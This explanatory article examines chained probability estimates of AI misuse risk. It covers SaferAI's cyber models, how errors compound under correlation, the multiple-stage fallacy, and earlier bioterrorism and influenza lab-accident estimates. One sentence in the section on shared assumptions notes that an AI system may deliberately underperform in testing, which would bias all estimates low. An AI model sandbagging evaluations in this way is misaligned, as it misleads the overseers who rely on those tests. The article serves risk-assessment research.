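# Estimating the Risk of AI Misuse in Biology, Finance and Other Domains Outside Cyber Offence

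## What is a chained estimate of AI misuse risk?

A chained estimate is a risk figure that an analyst gets by splitting the route from attempt to harm into successive steps, giving each step a number, and multiplying the numbers. The result is an amount of harm per year. In AI misuse, the harm is damage that people do with the help of an AI system, such as money that fraudsters take or deaths from a deliberately released pathogen. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. AI researchers adopted the method much more recently and have developed it furthest for cyberattacks, which leave plenty of records. Biological and chemical attacks, bank runs and political manipulation leave far fewer records, or records of the wrong kind, and it is unclear how well the method works for them.

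### Why a capability test is not enough

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems mostly manage misuse through testing. A company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, evaluates each new system, and adds safeguards if the system crosses that threshold. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that such thresholds cover only the source of the risk. A test score doesn't measure who would want to misuse the system, whom they would target, or what else would have to go right for them. A system could do very well on written virology questions, but an attacker's main obstacle could be hands-on laboratory work. A small improvement in writing believable scam emails could do a lot of harm because so many criminals send them.

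The thresholds are also vaguely worded. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's plain-language account of its work, cites an OpenAI threshold that depends on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Careful readers can disagree about what counts as meaningful, and they cannot work out how many casualties the phrase corresponds to.

Others besides SaferAI have identified this gap. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that AI performance on biological tests has improved markedly, but that what this means for the actual risk to society "remains unclear". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list the link from test results to real-world harm among the field's unsolved problems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a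 study of AI-assisted phishing, mapped the relevant variables and their causal links but found no standard way to turn evaluation results into probabilities. A chained estimate is an attempt to connect test results to the probability of real-world harm.

### The formula

For a given type of misuse, Murray and colleagues build the risk from four factors:

Expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

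The third factor usually hides most of the detail, because an attempt succeeds only if several things happen in order. So the analyst expands it:

Probability of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the same product in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and point out that it is the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not the steps are independent. Each number must describe only the attempts that succeeded at the earlier steps. Attackers who get past a difficult first step are probably more skilled than average, so their chance at the second step should be higher than that of attackers in general. An estimator who forgets this will set the later numbers too low.

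Sometimes an attacker has two ways to get through a step. If one works 20% of the time and the other 10%, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%.

An invented example shows how the pieces fit. Criminal groups send fake invoices to companies and hope that someone pays.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the fraud | 100 | 120 | ×1.2 |
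| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | ×1.5 |
| Invoice reaches someone who can pay | 50% | 60% | +10 points (×1.2) |
| That person believes it | 10% | 15% | +5 points (×1.5) |
| Payment clears before the bank stops it | 40% | 40% | none |
| Loss per success, in dollars | 50,000 | 50,000 | none |
| Expected annual loss, in dollars | 2.0 million | 6.48 million | ×3.24 |

The baseline risk is the estimated risk if the actors had no help from AI. In this example, they would make 2,000 attempts a year, 2% would succeed, and the 40 successes would cost 2 million dollars in total. With AI, they make 3,600 attempts, 3.6% succeed, and the expected loss is 6.48 million dollars. The marginal risk is the difference, 4.48 million dollars. Uplift is the change AI makes to an individual step, and the table gives it both as a multiple and in percentage points.

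No single factor rose by more than half, yet the total more than tripled because modest changes compound along a chain. Errors in the inputs compound in the same way.

It also matters whether a gain is stated in percentage points or as a multiple, because the effect of a gain in points depends on the step's starting probability. A five-point gain multiplies the whole estimate by six if the step starts at 1%, but raises it by only about 6% if the step starts at 80%. So an experiment's finding of "a five-point improvement" can't be translated into a change in risk until someone has estimated the starting probability.

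Marginal risk in this sense is the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it. In SaferAI's cyber work, the baseline comes largely from data from before 2024. The difference therefore measures the total risk AI adds, which can be much more than one new system adds to the risk from those already on the market.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI models its approach on WASH-1400, the reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. WASH-1400 broke a core meltdown into smaller failures and put a probability on each. Critics attacked the numbers, and the Commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 unfolded through such events. SaferAI similarly hopes to produce rough numbers for AI that others can attack and improve.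 The analogy is weak in one respect, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes clear. Engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system in open-ended use.

The method starts by choosing risk scenarios, each of which specifies an actor, a target and a method of attack. For cyber offence, the available categories gave 560 combinations, too many to model. The team narrowed them down by how common each attack had been, how plausible it was (amateur hackers rarely go after well-guarded defence targets) and how much AI seemed likely to help. After several rounds with four cybersecurity experts, nine scenarios remained. Murray and colleagues admit that this selection favours attacks with a history over new ones that AI might make possible, but they think the bias is tolerable over twelve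 months.

The next stage is decomposition, in which the team splits each scenario into the four factors and the success factor into steps. Finer steps are easier for an expert to judge, and they match the narrow skills that benchmarks test. But two experts may picture different mechanisms for the same small step, in which case the combined figure does not describe a coherent attack. The team's working rule is to keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step, and to leave out any step whose failure would not stop the attack. Risk modellers often add a "leak" term for routes to success that they have not thought of. SaferAI set this term to zero, which pushes the estimates down.

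The third step is to estimate the baseline numerically, using base rates (how often such events have happened), incident reports and case studies. A domain expert then reviews the estimates. To test the review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test was clever, but it involved only one reviewer, in a field with good records. Even in that field, estimates of total damage are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues anchor their own cyber model to an estimate of $500 billion in global damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI for 2024.

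For the AI side of the comparison, the team uses key risk indicators, which are measurements that an analyst treats as evidence for a number in the chain. An indicator could be a benchmark score, the result of an expert team's attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, an incident report, or the result of an uplift trial, in which people do a task with and without AI help. SaferAI chose benchmarks because anyone can rerun them cheaply on the next AI system released. Uplift trials are more informative, but they are expensive and apply to one system, which newer ones soon overtake. The team picked two benchmarks from more than twenty in cybersecurity: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities that companies had paid outsiders to find.

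In the fifth step, experts use their judgement to convert benchmark scores into probabilities. They consider an AI system that solves benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty at least nine times in ten, and almost nothing harder. Then they estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to that system would get through a given step of the attack. Repeating the question for about five levels of difficulty gives a curve from score to probability, from which the team can read off a value for any AI system with a known score. This structured way of getting estimates from experts is called expert elicitation, and it is slow. One scenario took eight weeks and cost 10,000 dollars. To save effort, the team did not ask about uplift for steps with a baseline probability of success above 85%, which is reasonable because even perfect AI help could multiply that probability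 by no more than about 1.18.

### From ranges to a distribution

The sixth step combines the estimates for all the factors. For each factor, the experts have given a three-point estimate: a best guess, a lowest plausible value and a highest plausible value. They have also stated how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest, which makes that range a credible interval.

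The analysts fit a smooth curve to each of these ranges. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they use the PERT distribution, which has a lower limit *a*, a most likely value *m*, an upper limit *b* and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6. If the most likely number of attempts per group is 20 and the fitted limits are 10 and 60, the mean is 25. Multiplying only the most likely values would use 20 instead and give an estimate that is too low. Ranges with a long upper tail, like this one, are common in this kind of work.

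Multiplying whole distributions by hand is rarely practical, so the analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each factor's distribution, multiplies the values and records the product, then repeats this thousands of times. The recorded products form a distribution for the risk, which the analysts can use to find a median or a 95th percentile. If 700 of 10,000 draws for the invoice fraud exceeded 10 million dollars, the analysts would put the probability of exceeding that figure at 7%. SaferAI takes all the values in a given draw from the same expert, so that a draw does not combine an optimist's number for one step with a pessimist's number for the next.

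The spread in the result reflects the experts' uncertainty about the factors and leaves out chance variation from year to year. The 7% is therefore the probability that the *average* annual loss exceeds $10 million. This distinction hardly matters for a fraud that succeeds a hundred times a year, but it matters a great deal for rare catastrophes. For example, a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people has an expected harm of 10 deaths a year, although nobody dies in almost every year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably understates the total where extreme outcomes dominate, and they recommend modelling such tail risks separately.

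### What SaferAI has tested

The methodology paper's abstract describes the method as validated through extensive use on cyber offence, which needs some qualification. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports on all nine models, but nine human experts estimated the AI uplift in only one, a ransomware attack on a small company. Language models prompted to play cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. On the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the humans', but they often gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimate of total risk was also lower.

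In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. No single factor drove the increase in all seven. The paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI says nobody has yet compared the models with real incident data. The exercise does seem to show where in the chain AI matters. In the ransomware model, for example, gaining higher access rights on a machine was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for attackers without AI, and the order was reversed for attackers with AI.

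A commenter on SaferAI's online write-up doubted that the chain is worth the trouble. He suspected that experts would do better if they were simply given a description of the AI system and asked for the expected damage. He argued that attacks multiply when they turn out to be profitable and that defenders spend more once they start losing money, and that a product of separately estimated factors misses both effects. SaferAI conceded that its models treat the factors as independent and hold defences fixed. It replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single overall figure would not show where the risk comes from. The second point is a good argument that the chain is useful, but not that it is accurate. On accuracy, SaferAI cited some older research in favour of splitting questions up and said it would like to compare the two approaches, but it has not done so yet. The objection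 is probably strongest in areas like fraud, where criminals and banks adjust to each other within months.

### Beyond cyber offence

Murray and colleagues designed the method for use beyond cyber offence, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. They argue that it can apply to these domains because each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They expect that the method may need adapting for other domains, and they note that people who know both AI and biology may be scarcer than people who know both AI and cybersecurity. They do not claim that the method works for bias or for diffuse harms that build up through many cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market.

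SaferAI has since said it is applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. As of October 2026 it does not appear to have published a finished model outside cyber offence, though it could have shared one only with its government partners. Jackson and colleagues, including several from SaferAI, discuss these risks alongside cyber offence in a September 2026 paper, but state that they propose no complete quantitative model for any domain.

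Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's structure to both cyber and biological misuse in one paper. For cyber, they produced a numerical estimate, but every success probability and attack volume in it was a placeholder they chose themselves. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number, and used the chain only to list what was missing.

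## What happens to error when uncertain estimates are multiplied?

Each number in a chained estimate has a range of uncertainty, and the product has a wider range than any single number. How much wider it is depends mainly on whether the individual numbers are wrong in the same direction.

### Five factors, each uncertain by a factor of three

Suppose a chain has five factors, and for each one the analyst is 90% sure that the true value lies between a third of the best guess and three times it. A best guess of 30 attempts a year, for example, has a range of 10 to 90. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, is convenient for such a range. The best guess is then the median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it.

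The lognormal distribution suits counts, losses and small probabilities. It doesn't suit a probability of 40%, because three times that is more than 100%. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution that stays between 0 and 1. But the lognormal keeps the arithmetic simple. *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) gives formulae for it that need only a desk calculator, not Monte Carlo simulation.

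Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so on the logarithmic scale the range grows only with the square root of the number of factors. For *n* factors, each uncertain by a factor of *k*:

Uncertainty of the product = k^√n = 3^√5 ≈ 12

So the 90% range for the product runs from a twelfth of its median to twelve times its median. Multiplying the five upper limits together would have given 3^5, or 243, times the median, but five independent guesses are hardly ever all far too low at once. Usually one that is too low partly cancels one that is too high.

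If the errors are perfectly correlated, nothing cancels and the factor really is 243. Most real chains probably fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of any two factors, the exponent becomes √(n + n(n − 1)ρ), which gives these results for the same five factors:

| Correlation between errors | 90% range, as a factor either way | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
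| 0 (independent) | 12 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 28 |
| 1 (perfect) | 243 | 264 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the factor.

The last column matters because expected harm is a mean, and the long upper tail of a lognormal pulls its mean above its median. In this example, the mean of each factor is 1.25 times its median. If the errors are independent, the means multiply, so the mean of the product is 1.25^5, or about three, times its median. An analyst who multiplies five best guesses and gets 10 deaths a year has calculated the median. The expected figure is about 30, although there is a 77% chance that the true figure is below that.

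If the errors are perfectly correlated, the mean lies above the top of the 90% range. It then depends almost entirely on the far end of the tail, where there is hardly any evidence. An expected harm calculated from such a chain is not very informative unless the analyst also reports the median and a high percentile.

These results don't depend much on each factor being exactly lognormal. The teaching notes *Lognormal Distribution* explain that a product of independent positive quantities tends towards a lognormal under fairly broad conditions, for the same reason that sums tend towards a bell curve.

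The input ranges are a weaker point. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared past measurements of physical quantities, national population projections and US energy projections with later values to quantify experts' overconfidence in their stated ranges. If the five ranges in the example should have been a factor of 5 wide instead of 3, the product's uncertainty would be a factor of 37 instead of 12, even with independent errors.

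### How shared assumptions correlate the errors

Conditional probabilities account for dependence between events, such as a group's success at one step and at the next, but not for dependence between the analyst's errors. If the analyst has overrated the skill of the typical criminal group, every probability in the chain will be too high, even if each one is carefully conditioned on the steps before it.

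Estimates for different steps also share an assumption about how capable the AI system is. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models treat their parameters as independent and that this is "rarely justified", because an AI system's abilities tend to rise together. A system useful for writing malware is probably also useful for hiding it. An expert who underrates the system will therefore underrate its help at several steps.

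Testing can introduce the same kind of error. Evaluators may fail to draw out everything a system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues point out that this would make the estimates too low in all of their risk models at once. They expect that if a model included the probability of this happening, it would outweigh every other parameter.

The factors outside the success chain are linked too. More people will presumably attempt an attack if it is more likely to work, but Murray and colleagues do not model this. In a companion paper from SaferAI, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between probabilities, and they call for models that include it.

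*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) is much more optimistic about error. It describes a method for scoring AI-written biological instructions by multiplying the estimated success probabilities of their steps, and claims that deviations of about 10% in those probabilities change the final score by only about 1%. This is plausible only if the deviations mostly cancel out. If all the probabilities in a ten-step chain were 10% too high, the product would be 2.6 times too high. One statistical model supplies every probability, so a bias in it could easily affect them all.

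An analyst can represent a shared cause, such as attacker skill, by adding it to the model as a variable that influences several steps. Where the cause is unclear, a *copula* can link the factors statistically while leaving the distribution of each one unchanged. Someone then has to estimate the links, and five parameters have ten pairs between them, while ten parameters have forty-five. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty about these extra numbers can defeat the purpose of adding them. A simpler option is to run the calculation once with independent errors and once with strongly correlated ones, and report both results.

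Treating each step as either a success or a failure leaves out some of the dependence between steps, even before any numbers are estimated. The cyber models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* do this, so they miss how a partly successful step can make a later one harder or raise the victim's recovery costs.

### Where uplift compounds and where it runs out

Uplift from AI multiplies along a chain of steps, as error does. An uplift of 1.5 on each of three steps raises the whole estimate by a factor of 3.4. If the true uplift per step is 1.2, the factor is only 1.7, and if it is 2, the factor is 8. An expert could reasonably give any of these three figures for a single step, and because all three steps involve the same AI system, a mistake about one step is likely to recur in the others.

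Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, so a 90% success rate can rise by a factor of at most 1.11. A chain of three steps with success rates of 90%, 60% and 5% succeeds 2.7% of the time. An AI system that made the first two steps certain would raise this to 5%. One that only doubled the success rate of the third step would raise it to 5.4%.

This is why analysts look for bottlenecks, but help with other steps also counts. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI model for protein design, argues that a biological tool can matter without changing the chain on its own. It cites a 2020 study by Sandberg and Nelson, which assumed that biological events and actors follow a power law (small ones are common and very large ones rare). On that assumption, easing several steps makes success more likely because it effectively shortens the chain.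 The paper judges that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps in its own chain, but it calls this judgement subjective. The judgement covers only whether a step could become easier, not by how much, so it doesn't provide a number to use in the multiplication.

Anterola and colleagues argue, by contrast, that even very large AI help with the information-heavy stages of a biological attack may not substantially raise the chance of success while the physical stages remain very hard. This is true of the absolute probability, which can never exceed that of the hardest stage, but not of the relative increase. If AI raised the chance of success at the planning stage from 10% to 80%, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would rise eightfold, however hard the later stages were. The argument is therefore reassuring if planning was already fairly easy without AI, or if eight times the old risk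 would still be acceptable, which it may not be for an attack that could kill very many people.

### Routes that the chain leaves out

If an attacker has two independent routes through a step, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance of getting through is 36%. An estimate that includes only one route gives 20%, which is too low by a factor of 1.8. If this happens at two steps, the estimate for the whole chain is too low by a factor of 3.2.

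Anterola and colleagues divide their biological chain into six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. They treat acquisition and delivery as stages that an attacker could pass by any of several routes, and the other four as chokepoints. Assigning acquisition or delivery a single small probability and multiplying it with the rest, they write, "understates" the probability of success, so that stage is less of a barrier than it seems.

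The paper assigns no values to attack frequency or harm per attack for this chain, and experts have not yet supplied the stage-level uplift estimates it calls for. The argument therefore shows the direction of the error but not its size. Anterola and colleagues also leave open whether the two stages offer enough substitutes, and think the answer may depend on who the attacker is.

The 36% figure assumes that the attacker can try both routes and that the routes succeed or fail independently. If both routes demand the same skill, an attacker who lacks it will fail at both, so the true figure is closer to 20%. The attacker may also be able to try only one route, a case that Murray and colleagues handle separately in their method. Their example is a thief who could take data out over the network or through an insider, but can't use both because of the risk of exposure.

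Estimators can also overstate the combined probability of several routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes and then adds them up, which makes almost anything look likely. Six routes at 20% add up to 120%, which is impossible. If the six routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 74%, and it is lower if they share a weakness.

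An estimate can leave out whole scenarios as well as routes. Workshop participants consulted by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they model only a few of a vast number of scenarios. A lower bound can help to compare two defences, but it is poor evidence that a system is safe. The estimate may not even be a lower bound if the numbers for the included scenarios are too high.

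Anterola and colleagues outline a trigger for extra safeguards. It would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift in success probability exceeded a threshold fixed in advance, such as a doubling, and the uplift were concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery. High percentiles are very sensitive to correlation between errors. In the five-factor example, the 90th percentile is about 7 times the median if the errors are independent and about 72 times if they are perfectly correlated. Two teams with the same experts and the same ranges could therefore disagree about whether the trigger had been reached only because they assumed different correlations.

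### How finely to split the chain

Finer steps are useful because they make the questions easier. An expert who estimates a whole attack has to weigh many things at once, and usually can't say afterwards which of them mattered. Separate steps let the analyst see the bottleneck and vary one number at a time to find where better evidence would narrow the result most.

The case against splitting a step further is that experts know things they can't spell out. Someone who has watched many intrusions may have a good sense of how often a state-backed group gets into a network. Murray and colleagues accept that replacing that one question with a list of specific methods will inevitably leave out some methods that the expert's overall judgement had covered. Each further split also makes it easier for experts to picture different mechanisms. Murray and colleagues therefore don't split a step when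 records show how often it succeeds but not how.

Workshop participants doubted that current data justify very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy and be highly sensitive to poorly grounded assumptions. Detailed models also take a lot of work, because experts may have to estimate tens of parameters for a single model.

The earlier arithmetic gives a rough test of when splitting an estimate into steps improves accuracy. Suppose experts could judge the full product directly to within a factor of 12. Five separate estimates with independent errors would be as accurate overall if each were within a factor of 3. With perfectly correlated errors, each would have to be within a factor of about 1.6, which seems hard to achieve for steps that nobody has observed. Splitting therefore improves accuracy only if the smaller questions are considerably easier or the errors are largely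 independent. It can still be worth doing to find the bottleneck.

### Do long chains push estimates towards zero?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, because people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. If ten stages each have a true conditional probability of 95%, the whole chain has about a 60% chance of succeeding. An estimator who never goes above 80% for any stage will put that chance at 11% or less.

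Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of a prediction market on a US presidential nomination. The market put one candidate's chance at 75%, which implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. The entry suggests that without the market's price, those two estimates would have sounded overconfident.

The chain rule is correct for any number of steps, provided that each probability is conditional on success at all earlier steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. Averaged across all attackers, each step has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying these five probabilities gives 3%. But 90% of those who pass the first step are skilled, so the correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and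 90%, and their product is 30%. Using the unconditional probabilities makes the estimate too low by a factor of more than nine.

This answers the mathematical objection but not the psychological one. Experts must still be willing to assign 90% to a step that seemed about 50% likely when they considered it alone. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's chain of estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the approach.

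Multiplying estimates can also overstate misuse risk. Estimates that are too close to the middle lower the product when the true probabilities are close to 100%, but raise it when one step rarely succeeds. If four steps succeed 95% of the time and a fifth only 1% of the time, the chain succeeds 0.8% of the time. An expert who moves those figures to 80% and 10% will get 4%, which is five times too high. Biological chains may well contain such a step, so we can't assume that a long chain underestimates the risk.

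## How did earlier chained models of terrorism and laboratory accidents fare?

Analysts multiplied probabilities to estimate the risk of bioterrorism, laboratory accidents and nuclear terrorism years before anyone did so for AI. Nobody can check these models against outcomes, because the events they describe have happened rarely or never. But critics examined them closely in print, and mostly disputed assumptions that a model of AI misuse also has to make.

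### The US bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006 and published the report that October. A presidential directive had made the department responsible for such assessments, which were meant to guide spending on biodefence.

The assessment covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each stage of a possible attack, such as the choice of target or whether the authorities intercept the attackers. Each path through the tree is a chain, and the analysts combined its probability with a separate estimate of casualties. With few past attacks to count, they relied heavily on experts to estimate the branch probabilities. They treated the attackers' decisions as chance events, much as a reactor study treats a pump failure.

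The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council, which convenes scientists to advise the US government, to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also criticised probability models that were needlessly complicated, with detail "far exceeding existing data", and questioned how the assessment represented terrorist behaviour. The reviewers advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected these faults. The department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

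Better checking would have caught the mathematical mistakes, and a simpler model would have suited the data better. The question about terrorist behaviour is harder because it concerns whether an event tree is the right kind of model.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the use of event trees for terrorism in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and calculated them as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the harm if it does. These probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and Ezell and colleagues saw no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorists and earthquakes.

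Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem too difficult. He would then choose the third, making the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might try whatever the experts ranked first. The ranking would then prove correct even if the experts had drawn it up at random.

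Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can do his own research. In the main example, the attacker has two plans, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. The defender can spend the whole budget against one plan, which cuts that plan's death toll to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the toll of either plan to 200,000. The conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B and recommends defending against that plan alone. If the attacker knows no more than the defender, this is correct, because it saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 480,000. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work, and switches to plan A if it wouldn't, defending against B alone still saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves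 576,000.

The example also shows why estimating the number of attempts separately from the chance of success is risky. An attacker who can't check either plan always attacks, and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can check both plans attacks only if at least one would work, which happens 72% of the time, and then always succeeds. By their numbers, a successful attack is more likely in the second case, yet Brown and Cox call it the case with the lowest risk to the defender because an attack is less likely. An analyst who noticed the fall in attempts but kept the old success rate would multiply 72% by 60%, get 43%, and wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

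Base rates can mislead in a similar way. Another invented example from the same paper concerns a defender who has records of two types of attack but doesn't know that some of the attackers are much better trained than others:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
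| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as often for each group of attackers, but the defender sees only the bottom row, where type A looks about four times as dangerous. The totals are misleading because elite attackers have nearly always chosen type A. If the defender strengthens the defences against type A, some of these attackers will switch to type B and succeed more often. Records of past fraud or hacking have the same limitation because they reflect which criminals chose which methods before AI tools were available. AI could change those choices as well as the success rates.

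Ezell answered that Brown and Cox had only "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified. One suggested remedy was for intelligence analysts to consider what terrorists know when assessing the probability of an attack. In a rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox wrote that this "may be worse than useless" if the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

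Their examples are all invented, so they show that the multiplication can mislead but not how often it does. They accept that analysts can model what an attacker will learn, for example with game trees that represent each side's decisions in turn. That requires assumptions about what the attacker wants and can find out, which may be as hard to support as the probabilities they would replace. When nobody knows what the attacker will learn, they recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender lists all the attack probabilities consistent with the evidence and chooses the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In the two-plan example, a defender who didn't know whether the attacker could check plan B would split the budget.

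### Accidents with enhanced influenza viruses

Two published estimates of the same kind of laboratory accident differ by a factor of about 40 million. This is despite laboratory accidents being what should be an easier case for a chained estimate than terrorism, because they usually involve no adversary and there are records of laboratory infections.

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and gave an illustrative risk calculation for influenza. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who ran such experiments in Rotterdam, responded with his own calculation in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He started from the same US infection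 records but lowered the estimate to account for his laboratory's precautions. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument and applied it to many laboratories.

| Input or result | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Klotz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection of a worker, per laboratory-year | at least 1 in 500 | below 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
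| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 10% |
| Laboratories and period | one, for 1 year | one, for 1 year | 30, for 10 years |
| Chance of an escape that spreads | 0.01% to 0.1% | below 1 in 33 billion | 0.003% |
| Deaths if there is a pandemic | 2 million to 1.4 billion | no figure | 140 million |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 to 1.4 million | no figure | 4,200 |

Lipsitch and Inglesby's printed figure of 2 million deaths looks like a slip. They assume that a pandemic would infect at least 24% of 7 billion people and kill at least 1% of those infected, which comes to about 17 million deaths. Their lower figure for expected deaths also fits 17 million.

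The two sides differ by a factor of 2,000 on infection and 20,000 on spread, so spread accounts for more of the gap. Klotz used Fouchier's infection rate and still got 4,200 expected deaths. If he had also used Fouchier's highest figure for spread, he would have got about one expected death.

Fouchier began with the 5% to 60% range that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used for the chance of spread. He divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers should shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone exposed, and by 2 because he expected the altered viruses to spread less well in people. For the chance of infection, he noted that none of the recorded cases involved a virus. He assumed that sealed cabinets, training and similar precautions made his laboratory at least ten times safer than an ordinary one, and lowered the estimate further to account for vaccination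 and antiviral drugs.

In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten "arbitrary" and said that Fouchier had no data for the quarantine factor either. They thought that vaccines and drugs, given promptly and in favourable conditions, would reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. Many of the workers in the original records had already had vaccines or prompt treatment, so reducing the risk again for these measures would count their benefits twice. They also objected to his claim that zero recorded viral infections in *N* years implied a rate below 1/*N*, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*N*.

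Their most damaging objection is that Fouchier multiplied the benefits of his precautions as if they failed independently, when several can fail together. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the two measures together can't cut the chance of spread by more than a factor of ten, however well they work in the other nine cases. Workers may also take material out of a secure laboratory believing it is harmless, as happened in three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The source laboratory's cabinets, training and quarantine rules then do little to protect the people who receive it.

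In his *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), Fouchier conceded that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines were not available for every strain, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He rejected Klotz's 10% chance of spread and his figure of 30 laboratories, saying that "just over a handful" did this work. A later paper, *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, puts the number at 14 as of 2017. Using 14 instead of 30 would roughly halve Klotz's result, a small change compared with the dispute over spread.

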